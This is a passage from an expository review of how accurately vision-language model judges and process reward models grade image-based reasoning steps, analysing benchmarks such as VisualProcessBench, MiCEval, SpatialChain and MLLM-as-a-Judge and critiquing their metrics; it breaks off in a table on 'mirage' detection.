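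One misreading can also produce several incorrect steps. In another published example, a model has to find how many roots two functions share, one given as a formula and the other as a graph. It misreads where the graph crosses the axis, compares the roots and gives a wrong answer, and all three steps are labelled "incorrect". A judge that accepts the misreading will probably accept the other two steps, since they follow from it. The 7,691 incorrect steps therefore come from a smaller number of separate mistakes.

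The researchers leave out neutral steps when they score a judge. Of the remaining 24,276 steps, 68.3% are correct, so a judge that marks every step correct is 68% accurate. Its F1 is 2 × 0.683 × 1 / 1.683 = 0.81 on correct steps and 0 on incorrect steps, so its macro-F1 is about 0.41. A judge that marks a random 68.3% of steps correct has a macro-F1 of 0.50.

GPT-4o's macro-F1, multiplied by 100, is 60.3. Many combinations of errors could produce this score. A judge that rejected 10% of the correct steps and caught 30% of the incorrect ones would get about 60, though it would be far too lenient. A judge that rejected 38% of the correct steps and caught 62% of the incorrect ones would also get about 60, though it would reject a great deal of good reasoning.

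The paper splits InternVL2.5-8B's score into an F1 of 76.8 on correct steps and 19.2 on incorrect ones. If both were calculated over all the steps pooled, the model marked about 14% of the incorrect steps and 13% of the correct ones as wrong, so its verdicts were almost unrelated to whether a step was right. Wang, Gao and colleagues looked through the open models' verdicts and found that these models tended to comment favorably on most steps and mark them as correct.

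How accurately a judge grades steps matters when it has to choose between solutions. The researchers had InternVL2.5-8B write eight solutions per question and had a judge pick the one with the best step scores. Without selection, the model's average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 32.8%. With InternVL2.5-78B as the judge, which has a macro-F1 of 52.6, accuracy rose only to 34.2%, because the judge gave most solutions similar scores.

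VisualPRM, the researchers' own judge, raised it to about 41%. It is a process reward model, a model trained to score each reasoning step. Its macro-F1 is 62.0 with only 8 billion parameters. To label its training data without human annotators, the researchers had a model continue the solution 16 times from each step, and they counted the step as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer.

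This rule is lenient toward misreadings. In the museum example, "The May bar stands at 40" would count as correct if a single continuation reread the bar correctly or made a second error that canceled out the first. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, found that steps with very few successful continuations often have unreliable positive labels. In the newer version of the training data they used, only 3.57% of the steps count as incorrect, compared with 32% of the non-neutral steps in VisualProcessBench. The gap is large, though the figures aren't directly comparable because different models wrote the solutions. Li, Huang and colleagues matched the full dataset's performance with a tenth of the data by selecting solutions that mixed correct and incorrect steps and had more reliable labels.

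### Macro-F1 and micro-F1

Li and colleagues call their overall score on VisualProcessBench "micro-F1", but that term usually means a single score calculated by pooling the verdicts on both classes. When every step gets exactly one verdict, the pooled score equals accuracy. Under that definition, the judge that marks every step correct would have a micro-F1 of 0.68 but a macro-F1 of 0.41.

Li and colleagues say they follow the benchmark's own protocol, so "micro" probably refers to how they combine the five source datasets. Wang, Gao and colleagues describe their overall score as a micro average of the macro-F1 scores on those datasets. A score of 65 would be good under this definition, but if it were micro-F1 in the usual sense, it would be lower than the score a judge would get by passing every step.

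### Newer judges

*Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) tested later models on the same benchmark in March 2026. The paper is mainly about a method for checking visual claims separately, but it also reports each judge's scores without that method. The judge is given the image, the question and the earlier steps, and grades one step at a time. All scores in the table are macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

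| Judge | Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) | Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-78B | 52.6 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9 | 53.57 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.5 | 57.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.3 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | – | 58.51 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | – | 62.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 67.13 |

The two columns are not quite comparable. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B appear in both and score three to four points lower in the second, perhaps because the prompt was different. GPT-4o might also have scored a few points lower there, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over it is probably larger than the seven points in the table.

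Even 67 is a modest score. A judge that marked 10% of the correct steps as wrong could get it by catching about 42% of the incorrect ones. Newer, larger models are not always much better. Qwen3-VL-235B has more than three times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-VL-72B but scores only 1.3 points higher.

None of these judges is a general-purpose model from 2026, and current general-purpose models may do considerably better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's one new judge, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters, scores 67.46, but it relies on the separate check of visual claims.

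### How many of the errors are visual

VisualProcessBench has no human labels for the type of error. Wang, Guan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to assign a type to every incorrect step, and report that visual misinterpretation dominates. The other categories were logical errors, calculation errors, knowledge errors and incomplete steps. Gemini was given the question, the image and the full solution, was told which step was wrong, and was asked to choose the category that best explained the error. Human annotators then reviewed a subset of its choices and corrected the mistakes they found.

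The paper describes the resulting distribution as human-verified, but Gemini alone judged the steps outside that subset. Knowing that a step was wrong made the task easier, but the prompt did not include the correct answer, so Gemini had to read the figure itself to recognize a misreading. If it misread the figure in the same way as the solution, it would have had to attribute the error to logic or arithmetic, and visual errors would be undercounted. Steps that merely repeat an earlier misreading could instead cause visual errors to be overcounted. In the example with the graph, Gemini could reasonably have attributed all three incorrect steps to vision, although the model misread the graph only once.

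In ProJudgeBench, the 936 visual errors are under 9% of the wrong steps, and reasoning errors are about 74%. Some of its problems have no image, and many are at competition level, where reasoning errors are especially common. A judge that is good at logic and poor at reading figures would therefore score higher on ProJudgeBench than on VisualProcessBench. ProJudgeBench's human labelers also had reference solutions, but Gemini did not.

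Of the two benchmarks, only ProJudgeBench has scores for each type of error, and those may depend on whether the judge named the error type correctly. The published VisualProcessBench scores are broken down by source dataset. Wang, Guan and colleagues had an error type for every incorrect step and a verdict on it from each judge they tested. That was enough to calculate how many visual errors each judge caught, but they did not publish that figure.

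## How far judges and people agree on what the image shows

The scores on the two step-label benchmarks mix perception steps with inference steps. In December 2025, Uppaal and colleagues tested judges on perception steps separately. They drew 300 questions from MMEvalPro, 100 from each of the three older benchmarks it combines: MMMU (college exam questions), ScienceQA (school science) and MathVista (mathematics with figures). ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason before answering, wrote a reasoning chain for each question.

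The judge receives the image, the question and the chain, but not the correct answer. It then does four things:

1. It briefly describes the image.
2. It splits the chain into sentences and treats each sentence as a step.
3. It labels a step "perception" if it describes or interprets the image, and "reasoning" if it draws a conclusion.
4. It labels each perception step "unfaithful" if it misrepresents or contradicts the image, and "faithful" otherwise.

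Steps classed as reasoning get no faithfulness label, so a misreading of the image in one of these steps can go unnoticed. For example, the judge could class "June was the busiest month" as reasoning and never check it against the chart. A person following the same rules would skip it too, so the judge and the person would agree even if the claim were wrong.

Two of the paper's authors were the human annotators. They received the same material as the judge and recorded how many perception steps each chain had and how many of those were unfaithful. The average chain had 5.7 steps. One annotator counted an average of 3.2 perception steps per chain and the other 3.4, and both found an average of 0.6 unfaithful steps.

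The table gives the ICC between the judges' counts and the human counts. The last three columns break down the ICC for unfaithful steps by source.

| Judge | Perception steps | Unfaithful steps | MMMU | ScienceQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
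| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.82 or 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

The three stronger judges, all from 2025, count perception steps much as people do but agree less with people on how many of those steps are false. The paper gives two values for Claude 4 Sonnet on MMMU with the same prompt. One of them, 0.82, may be a copying error, since both of Claude's values in the same row match Qwen's.

Uppaal and colleagues also varied the prompt for Claude 4 Sonnet. Its ICC for unfaithful steps was 0.69 when it described the image first and 0.66 when it did not. When it had to both describe the image and justify every label, the ICC was 0.65, which the researchers attribute to the task becoming too complex. They tried giving the judge the coordinates of objects in the image, but their object detector was too unreliable for this to help.

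These differences are small. With 300 chains, an ICC of 0.69 has a margin of error of about ±0.06. Comparing judges on the same chains reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but the study doesn't establish that describing the image helps, or that Claude 4 Sonnet is a better judge than Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

The December 2025 version of the paper doesn't report how well the two annotators agreed with each other, which is the obvious comparison for the 0.69. Both averaged 0.6 unfaithful steps, but that doesn't show they agreed, because they may have found them in different chains. Claude 4 Sonnet did about as well as a person if the annotators' ICC with each other was 0.7, but much worse if it was 0.95.

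The paper is also unclear about how it combines the raters. It describes the ICC as agreement "between the two human annotators and the VLM judge", which could mean a single value for all three. Such a value is roughly the average of the three pairwise ICCs, including the one between the two people. If the two people had an ICC of 0.9 with each other, an overall value of 0.69 would mean only about 0.59 between the judge and each person.

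### Counting errors and finding them

The annotators recorded how many steps were unfaithful, but not which ones. In one published example, the model states that Solution A has 5 particles and Solution B has 4. The annotator recorded two perception steps, one of them unfaithful. A judge that rejected only one of the counts would match this record, even if the annotator had rejected the other one.

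Suppose the museum chart has blue bars and an axis that starts at zero, and a model makes five statements about it.

| Step | Person | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The April bar stands at 30. | faithful | faithful |
| 2. The May bar stands at 40. | unfaithful | faithful |
| 3. The June bar stands at 45. | faithful | unfaithful |
| 4. The bars are green. | unfaithful | faithful |
| 5. The axis starts at zero. | faithful | unfaithful |
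| Number of unfaithful steps | 2 | 2 |

The person is right about all five steps. The judge misses both errors and rejects two true statements, so it agrees with the person only on step 1. Yet both count two errors. If their counts matched in every chain, and some chains had more errors than others, the ICC would be 1.

An ICC of 0.69 is unlikely to come from coincidence alone, because a judge has to distinguish bad chains from good ones to some extent to match the human counts that well. But it could do this using the difficulty of the image, for example, without identifying which statement is false.

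Counts are also easier to match when chains differ in length. Suppose a person finds 2, 3 and 9 perception steps in three chains of 4, 6 and 16 sentences. A judge that called half the sentences in each chain perception steps, without reading any of them, would count 2, 3 and 8, giving an ICC of 0.99. The chains in the study were up to 17 steps long, so part of the 0.93 for perception steps probably comes from differences in length. The same may be true of unfaithful steps, since a longer chain has more steps that could contain errors.

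A few very bad chains can also dominate the ICC. The worst chain had 8 unfaithful steps, 7.4 more than the average. Because the ICC uses squared differences, this chain contributes as much to the variance as about 150 chains with no unfaithful steps. Recognizing a very bad chain therefore raises a judge's ICC a lot, even if the judge often misses a single misreading in an otherwise good chain.

This version of the ICC ignores constant differences between raters, so a high ICC doesn't rule out that Claude 4 Sonnet is consistently too lenient. This matters because Uppaal and colleagues use Claude to measure the unfaithful perception rate, the share of perception steps that are unfaithful. The annotators' averages imply a rate of about 18% for ThinkLite-VL, while Claude's grading gives 13.4% for the same model on MMEvalPro's perception questions. The gap doesn't prove that Claude is too lenient,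 because the two figures cover different questions.

### Human labels for each description

Labels for individual descriptions have existed since 2024, when *MiCEval* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2024) collected them for 903 reasoning chains by four models, with 2,889 steps in total. Annotators first classified each step as description, reasoning or both. They then marked each description as fully correct, partially correct or unsupported, and noted whether an error concerned an object, an attribute such as color or count, or a relation between objects. They judged reasoning steps by other criteria, such as whether a step followed from the earlier ones.

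With no examples in its prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators on 63.1% of descriptions in the harder half of the dataset. The annotators marked 679 descriptions in this half as fully correct, which is 76% of the pure descriptions, or 70% if the 77 steps that combine description and reasoning are included. Calling every description fully correct would therefore have matched the annotators more often than GPT-4o did. The best of the seven judges in this test, LLaVA-1.6-Yi-34B, reached 70.4%.

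GPT-4o had trouble with logic as well as images, scoring only 64.9% when judging whether a reasoning step was logically correct. It also put about a third of the steps in the wrong category, compared with 13% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Zhou and colleagues also had judges score steps from 0 to 10, combined these into one score for each chain, and compared the results with human verdicts using Somers' D. Among pairs of chains that people rated differently, this is the share the judge orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. GPT-4o scored 0.208 when it graded a chain as a whole and 0.257 when it graded step by step. Using different criteria for descriptions and reasoning raised this only to 0.265, perhaps because Gemini 1.5 Pro had to sort the steps first and made mistakes. Applying both sets of criteria to every step gave 0.284, the best result in the study. If there were no ties,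 the judge ordered about 64% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

All of these judges date from 2024, and current models would probably do much better. The labels are still useful because they show which description a judge got wrong, and researchers could test newer judges against them.

### When one Claude model checks another

Uppaal and colleagues also tried to correct ThinkLite-VL's unfaithful steps. A detector finds the first unfaithful step in a chain, ThinkLite-VL rewrites that sentence, and the detector checks the new version. If it still fails, ThinkLite-VL gets up to two more attempts.

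To choose a detector, the researchers tested several on the early steps of reasoning chains, treating Claude 4 Sonnet's labels as correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an F1 of 97.8 on unfaithful steps. The 7-billion-parameter model, prompted to do the same job, had an F1 of 30.8.

The 97.8 shows that the two Claude models gave nearly identical labels, but not that the labels were right. Suppose 100 perception steps are false and both models catch the same 60, with no false rejections. Their F1 against each other is 100, but against human labels each has a recall of 60% and an F1 of 75. Only human labels would reveal the 40 errors that both missed. Shared errors are a particular risk with two models from the same developer, because their training may well be similar.

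The F1 of 97.8 and the ICC of 0.69 aren't comparable, so they don't show whether the Claude models agree with each other far more than with people. F1 is calculated from individual steps, and the ICC from totals per chain. In the five-step example, the judge found neither unfaithful step, so its F1 on those steps is 0, but the ICC could still be 1.

A judge can also have a high F1 and a low ICC. Suppose ten chains have two unfaithful steps each, and a judge finds 19 of the 20 with no false rejections. Its F1 is 97, but its ICC is 0 because the person's count is 2 for every chain, so there is no variation in the person's counts for the ICC to measure agreement on.

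The same problem affects the measured benefit of the corrections. On MMVP, a benchmark of 300 perception questions, the unfaithful perception rate fell from 8.4% to 1.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided which steps ThinkLite-VL had to rewrite and Claude 4 Sonnet measured the result, so a misreading that both models miss is not corrected or counted.

For example, suppose 120 of 1,000 perception steps are false and the Claude models notice only 84 of them. The measured error rate is 8.4%. After the corrections, 17 noticeable errors remain, so the measured rate is 1.7%, but the 36 overlooked errors are still there. The true rate has fallen by 56%, from 12% to 5.3%, but the measured rate has fallen by 80%.

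Repeated attempts could widen the gap because the process keeps a rewritten sentence once the detector accepts it, even if the detector has missed an error. Of the 3,315 rewritten steps that the detector accepted, 1,219 passed only on the second or third attempt.

Two results depend less on Claude. ThinkLite-VL's final answers, checked against a fixed answer key, improved from 35.0% to 39.7% correct, or by about 14 questions, so some corrections probably helped. When the researchers used Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, Claude 4 Sonnet measured an unfaithful rate of 2.1%, so the fall in this rate doesn't require two Claude models. But accuracy dropped to 32.0% with this detector, so a chain with fewer flagged steps does not necessarily lead to a better answer. People would have to label steps from before and after the correction, without knowing which were which, to find out how many false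 steps remain.

### Whether human disagreement sets a limit

People also disagree with each other, which limits how much a comparison with them can show. *SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) measured this disagreement in an October 2026 benchmark of questions about where things are in photographs, such as whether there are kittens to the right of some bread.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, works only from text, without the photograph. It receives the question, the correct answer, the model's response and a scene graph, which is a human-made list of the objects in the picture, their attributes and their spatial relations. It gives each reasoning chain a single faithfulness score from 0 to 1, which covers both perception and inference steps.

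Six people scored 198 chains from nine models, with two people scoring each chain. They used the judge's scoring rules but looked at the photograph instead of the scene graph, and they did not see the judge's scores. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation for the faithfulness scores. The correlation is 1 if two raters put the chains in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| Compared raters | Correlation |
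|---|---|
| Two people | 0.443 |
| Judge and one person | 0.488 |
| Judge and the consensus of both people | 0.574 |

The judge's correlation with people, 0.488, is higher than the correlation between people. This contradicts Sousa and colleagues' argument that agreement between people is the ceiling for any rater and that the judge has reached it. Individual scores include some noise, for example because an annotator is tired or unusually strict about one kind of phrasing. When two people are compared, the noise in both sets of scores lowers the correlation. A judge with less noisy scores can therefore agree with a person better than another person does.

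One can estimate the actual ceiling by assuming that each person's score combines a shared opinion with independent noise of the same size. A rater who gave exactly the shared opinion would then correlate at √0.443 = 0.67 with one person. The average of two people is less noisy, with a reliability of 2 × 0.443 / 1.443 = 0.61, so the same rater would correlate at √0.61 = 0.78 with the consensus. The judge's two results are each about 73% of these maximums, which implies a correlation of 0.73 with the shared opinion, compared with 0.67 for a single person. The judge may therefore predict the group's opinion slightly better than one annotator does, but it is below the ceiling.

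More annotators per chain would raise the limit. If all six people had scored every chain, a perfect rater's agreement with their average could have reached about 0.91. But averaging can't remove mistakes that the annotators share, such as all overlooking the same small object.

Some of the disagreement also had little to do with what the photographs showed. The judge scored 56 of the 198 chains low, while people scored them high. These chains mentioned fewer spatial relations than those the judge scored high. Sousa and colleagues explain that the judge penalized them for ignoring the relations in the scene graph, while people who saw only the photograph found them reasonable.

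The scoring rules encourage this. A score of 0.5 means a chain is mostly grounded but has weak or missing support in some step, while 0 means it invents something or contradicts the evidence. The paper calls a correct answer a shortcut if its chain scores 0.5 or less. GLM-4.1-9B has a shortcut rate of 45.3%, but only 0.3% of its correct answers have chains that score 0.4 or less. Nearly all of its shortcuts are therefore weakly supported chains, which may contain no false statement about the image.

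Sousa and colleagues repeated the grading with GPT-5.6. Its faithfulness scores had a correlation of 0.74 with Claude's. This was higher than Claude's correlation with people, though it was measured on a larger and different set of chains. The higher correlation is unsurprising because both judges read the same scene graphs. The two judges ranked the tested systems similarly, but their shortcut rates differed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rate was 26.0% with Claude as judge and 58.8% with GPT-5.6.

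People should agree more about individual perception steps, because whether a bar stands at 40 or 50 is a matter of fact. MiCEval supports this, reporting agreement of 0.877 on description steps. The measure used, S, corrects for chance by assuming that guessers choose every category equally often. With three categories, this score would mean that annotators agreed on about 92% of the steps. It somewhat overstates agreement, because people marked about four in five descriptions as fully correct, which makes chance agreement more likely than S assumes. Cohen's kappa, which accounts for this, would be closer to 0.74. The researchers also discarded chains on which the annotators reached no majority, which may have raised the reported agreement further.

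Even so, this agreement seems much better than the 0.443 that SpatialChain reports for whole chains, although the two statistics differ. Human disagreement therefore does little to explain a judge's poor performance on perception steps. Annotators who disagree about a step can also look at the image again together, which gives a better reference than averaging their first judgments.

### Asking people to review the judge's verdicts

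In July 2026, Yan, Yan and colleagues checked their judge in *See2Think* in a simpler way, by showing people its verdicts and asking whether they were reasonable. In their study, a model can request changes to the image while it reasons, such as highlighting an object, and an image editor returns the edited image. The judge, GPT-5.4, then picks the most important of these steps and gives it three scores of 0, 0.5 or 1: whether the change was relevant, whether the new image matches the request, and whether the model used the new image afterwards.

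The score for the new image comes closest to checking a perception step, although it compares an image with an instruction rather than a statement with an image. It is unclear whether GPT-5.4 received the images. The paper describes the judge as multimodal and as receiving the complete reasoning process, but the published prompt has slots only for text.

Two annotators reviewed the verdicts on 240 chains. On average, they rated 70.2% of the scores for the match between image and request as reasonable and 92.9% as at least partially reasonable. One annotator found 83.8% reasonable and the other 56.7%, so they disagreed on at least 65 of the 240 chains.

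This is weaker evidence than independent labels, because the annotators saw GPT-5.4's score and explanation before they formed an opinion. A fluent explanation can make a wrong score seem plausible, and an annotator who would have given a 0 might still accept a 0.5. The 92.9% also includes scores that the annotators considered slightly too high or too low, because the instructions allow "partially reasonable" for those.

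The three-point scale makes this worse, since a score of 0.5 is never more than half a point from the right one. GPT-5.4 gave a 0.5 for the match between image and request in 65% of cases (3,140 of 4,800). A judge that always answered 0.5 might also get a high approval rate. If the annotators had scored the images first, as annotators did in SpatialChain, Yan and colleagues could have counted how often GPT-5.4 accepted an image that people rejected.

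## What happens when the judge's image is taken away

A judge that agrees with people may have checked the response against the image, or it may have relied on clues in the text, such as a contradiction or an implausible claim. Researchers can test this by running the same judge with and without the image and comparing its agreement with people.

If a judge uses the image, removing it should make the judge agree with people less often, at least where visual errors matter. Most published experiments have judges grade or compare whole answers, so their results apply only indirectly to grading single steps.

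### Replacing the image with a description

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this experiment in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. Six of the paper's authors scored models' answers to questions about images on a scale of 1 to 5, and also chose the better of two answers. GPT-4V did the same tasks with the image, with only a detailed description written by GPT-4V, and with neither.

| GPT-4V's agreement with people | Image | Description only | Neither |
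|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 5 (correlation) | 0.490 | 0.435 | 0.299 |
| Pairs, ties included | 63.6% | 54.4% | 49.1% |
| Pairs, ties excluded | 77.3% | 87.8% | 86.8% |

In the first two rows, GPT-4V did best with the image and worst with neither the image nor a description. From the surprising result in the last row, Chen and colleagues suggest that language models could judge answers about images if they had good descriptions. But GPT-4V did almost as well in that row with neither, so the description can't be the main reason for the high score.

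The comparison may be flawed. The runs without the image used only 425 pairs, about a tenth of the data. When GPT-4V had the image, its agreement ranged from 65% to 92% depending on where the questions came from, so a different mix in the sample could account for much of the gap. With neither the image nor a description, GPT-4V gave verdicts on only 355 of the 425 pairs, and the rest may have been harder. Excluding ties could also have raised agreement if it removed the pairs GPT-4V itself called a tie, because GPT-4V could then avoid errors by calling a tie whenever it was unsure.

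The descriptions didn't help the models that cannot process images. GPT-3.5's correlation with human scores fell from 0.223 without a description to 0.154 with one, and LLaMA-2-70B and Mixtral-8x7B also did worse with descriptions. The long descriptions may have distracted these older models.

### The image reliance score

In April 2026, Zou and colleagues published a larger comparison with newer judges. Each judge chose which of two answers was better, and its accuracy is how often it chose the one people preferred. The image reliance score is the judge's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it.

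The researchers used 7,756 pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge and 1,247 from VL-RewardBench, a harder benchmark of pairs that several small models had got wrong. They first corrected human labels that they considered mistaken. In one case, people had preferred an answer that counted 27 flags in a photograph that clearly showed many more. The table gives accuracy in percent and the image reliance score (IRS) in percentage points.

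| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, without image | With | IRS | VL-RewardBench, without image | With | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.46 | 66.45 | 0.99 | 57.92 | 61.12 | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.94 | 66.92 | 1.98 | 53.71 | 56.25 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 62.46 | 65.28 | 2.82 | 55.44 | 59.46 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.32 | 56.21 | 2.89 | 42.63 | 44.76 | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.96 | 58.95 | −1.01 | 46.31 | 48.83 | 2.52 |
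| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.48 | 65.35 | −0.13 | 54.13 | 56.01 | 1.88 |

GPT-4o chose correctly in about 77 more of 7,756 pairs with the image than without it. On the larger benchmark, two judges did slightly worse with the image. Zou and colleagues conclude that judges are "nearly blind to images".

### A preference for the more informative answer

They attribute this to informativeness bias, a tendency to choose the answer with more explanation, facts or context even if it contradicts the image. To measure it, they had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. They told it to consider helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, and to disregard correctness. Human annotators made the same choice for 91% and 94% of pairs in samples of 100 from each benchmark.

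In MLLM-as-a-Judge, people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs and the less informative one in the other 32%. The researchers assume that the second group usually arose because the more informative answer contained an error. GPT-4o chose the preferred answer in 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second, a drop of 59.0 points. The drop was 52.9 points for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Random guessing would have scored 50% in both groups, so all three judges did worse than chance when people preferred the less informative answer.

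Informative answers tend to be longer, and judges are known to favor long answers. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition until the two answers differed in length by no more than five words. The drop shrank to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so length explains only part of it.

Zou and colleagues also argue that the judges could often answer the questions correctly themselves. In one example, the question is what is written at the top of the left page of an open book. One answer gives the correct heading, while the other describes both pages at length but places that heading on the right page. GPT-4o chose the longer answer and also placed the heading on the right page. When asked the question directly, it read the left page correctly.

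GPT-4o rewarded detail and also repeated a false claim from the answer it preferred. The claim may have influenced how it read the image. If so, step grading has the same weakness, since the judge reads a step such as "The May bar stands at 40" before or while it looks at the bar.

The paper illustrates this with examples but doesn't count how often a judge knew the answer and still chose wrongly. One experiment provides indirect evidence. GPT-4o first answered each question, then used its answer as a reference when comparing the two candidates. In the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, its accuracy rose only from 26.3% to 31.8%. Such a small gain suggests that in these pairs GPT-4o often didn't know the right answer or often failed to use it.

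### BIRCH

The researchers' remedy, called BIRCH, has the judge correct the candidate answers before it compares them:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image, fixes errors, removes unsupported claims and notes why it removed them.
2. It merges the two corrected answers into one, called the anchor.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and chooses the better one.

The anchor covers every detail that the candidate answers mention. For example, if an answer calls the plane in a photograph a Boeing 747 but the plane's model can't be identified, the anchor says "a commercial airliner". A caption or the judge's own answer might not mention the plane's model. The anchor's coverage keeps the judge from rejecting true details, as it did when it used its own answers as references. In one case, the judge faulted an answer for inferring from a visible charging cable that a car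 was electric or hybrid, because its own answer had named only the make.

The table shows accuracy in percent on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

| Judge and method | All pairs | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o with its own answer | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o with BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 |
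| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 79.9 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with BIRCH | 73.4 | 83.4 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 82.2 | 29.3 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B with BIRCH | 75.1 | 86.6 | 50.7 |

BIRCH raised all eight judges' scores on both benchmarks by 2.6 to 9.8 points. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o rose from 61.1% to 67.0%. The method needs one extra model call, which roughly doubled the time per pair in the one case the researchers measured. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was still below 50% in the last column, and the other two judges were barely above 50%.

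The paper shows two kinds of failure. In the first, a chart gives the number of likes on a TikTok star's content as 5,200 million, and one of the answers says 5.2 million. GPT-4o kept the 5.2 million in the anchor and then chose the wrong answer because it matched the anchor. The prompt makes this kind of error worse by describing the anchor to the judge as a "reliable and accurate reference answer". In the second, the question was what a boy's balloon was filled with. The anchor was fine, but the judge still chose a more detailed answer that didn't say what was in the balloon.

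The first failure is more relevant to step grading, because correcting an answer and labeling perception steps both require the judge to check each claim against the image. GPT-4o left the 5.2 million in place, which is a false acceptance. The second failure may be rarer in step grading, because the judge usually labels one statement at a time and has no more detailed alternative to prefer.

### Whether a small gap means that the judge ignores the image

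The image reliance score depends on the benchmark as well as the judge. If a judge can tell from the text alone which answer people prefer, adding the image can't improve its accuracy much.

In MLLM-as-a-Judge, a judge that always chose the more informative answer would be right in 68% of the pairs. This is slightly better than any of the eight judges did with the image and the ordinary prompt. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.6%. GPT-4o agreed with people more often without the image, when asked only which answer was more informative, than with the image, when asked which answer was better.

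A small average can also hide larger effects that cancel out. Zou and colleagues found that the image helped more in pairs where people preferred the less informative answer. The difference between the two groups of pairs was as large as 18.6 points for one judge. Suppose the image raises the overall accuracy of a judge with this difference by 1 point. With a 68:32 split, the image must then raise its accuracy by 13.6 points in the smaller group and lower it by 5.0 points in the larger one. Such a judge clearly uses the image, although its image reliance score is only 1. With the image, it sometimes rejects the more informative answer, which is right in some pairs and wrong in others.

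The score alone therefore doesn't show that a judge ignores the image. The BIRCH results are better evidence that judges underuse it. Given the same images, GPT-4o's accuracy on the difficult pairs rose 19 points when it had to correct the answers first, so it probably missed useful visual information with the ordinary prompt. But a model can also correct some claims from general knowledge, so running BIRCH without the image would be a good check.

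### Adding an image that should not matter

Omar, Jabarin and colleagues showed directly in *It's Not What the Image Shows* (September 2026) that an image can change many of a judge's verdicts without changing its accuracy. They gave thirteen vision-language models 200 English sentences, each containing a phrase that can be literal or figurative, such as "kick the bucket". Each model had to choose one of four labels, from fully figurative to fully literal, based on the sentence alone.

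Each judge labeled every sentence without an image, with an image of the meaning used in the sentence, and with an image of the opposite meaning. The prompt included an instruction to ignore the image. The correct label was the same in all three cases, so if a judge changed its label, at least one was wrong.

Adding the matching image changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding the misleading one changed 19.4%. For comparison, keeping the image but deleting the instruction to ignore it changed 11.6%. Newer and stronger judges changed fewer labels, but GPT-5.2 still changed 10.0% with the matching image and 9.1% with the misleading one.

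The judges changed about one label in five, but their agreement with the human majority stayed almost the same. It was 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with the matching image and 54.7% with the misleading one, so the image corrected about as many labels as it made wrong. An image reliance score calculated from these agreement rates would be close to zero despite the changed labels.

When a judge gave different labels with the two images, the label moved toward what the picture showed only 37% of the time. So a changed verdict, like unchanged accuracy, doesn't establish whether the judge used the content of the image.

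These results come from a figurative-language task that people also found difficult, but they may still matter for inference steps. A judge that grades a whole chain usually has the image in its input when it checks "30 + 40 + 45 = 125", although the image is irrelevant to that sum. If the effect carries over, the presence of an image would change some verdicts on inference steps.

In *BrowserArena* (2025), which tests models on website tasks, visual input also didn't help the judge. GPT-4o compared pairs of models and agreed with people 79% of the time when it read a text record of the models' actions. Agreement fell to 68% when it also received screen recordings, and to 48% when it received only the recordings. The test had only 25 tasks, so the drop from 79% to 68% amounts to about three tasks. The text record probably also contained most of what the judge needed.

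### Answers about blank or unrelated images

A judge without the image may also be unable to tell whether the model it is grading had a suitable image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, October 2026) studies "mirages", in which a model answers a question as if it had seen the relevant image when it had not. The researchers asked models questions with a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as a different X-ray), or an image of a different kind.

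The paper uses two judges to detect mirages. The text-only judge, GPT-4o-mini, received only the response, without the question, and used a prompt from earlier work by Asadi and colleagues. The other judge, GPT-5.5, received the question, the response and a caption of at most twelve words for each image. The paper calls this judge "image-aware", but it never received the images themselves in the main experiments.

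The text-only judge rejected many responses that had pointed out the problem. The table covers only responses that GPT-5.5 classified as acknowledging the problem, all from models without the researchers' special training.

| Image given to the model | Acknowledged the problem, according to GPT-5.5 | Still called a mirage by the text-only judge |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 136 | 33 (24.3%) |
| Wrong image of the same kind | 190 | 134 (70.5%) |
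| Image of a different kind | 257 | 171 (66.5%) |

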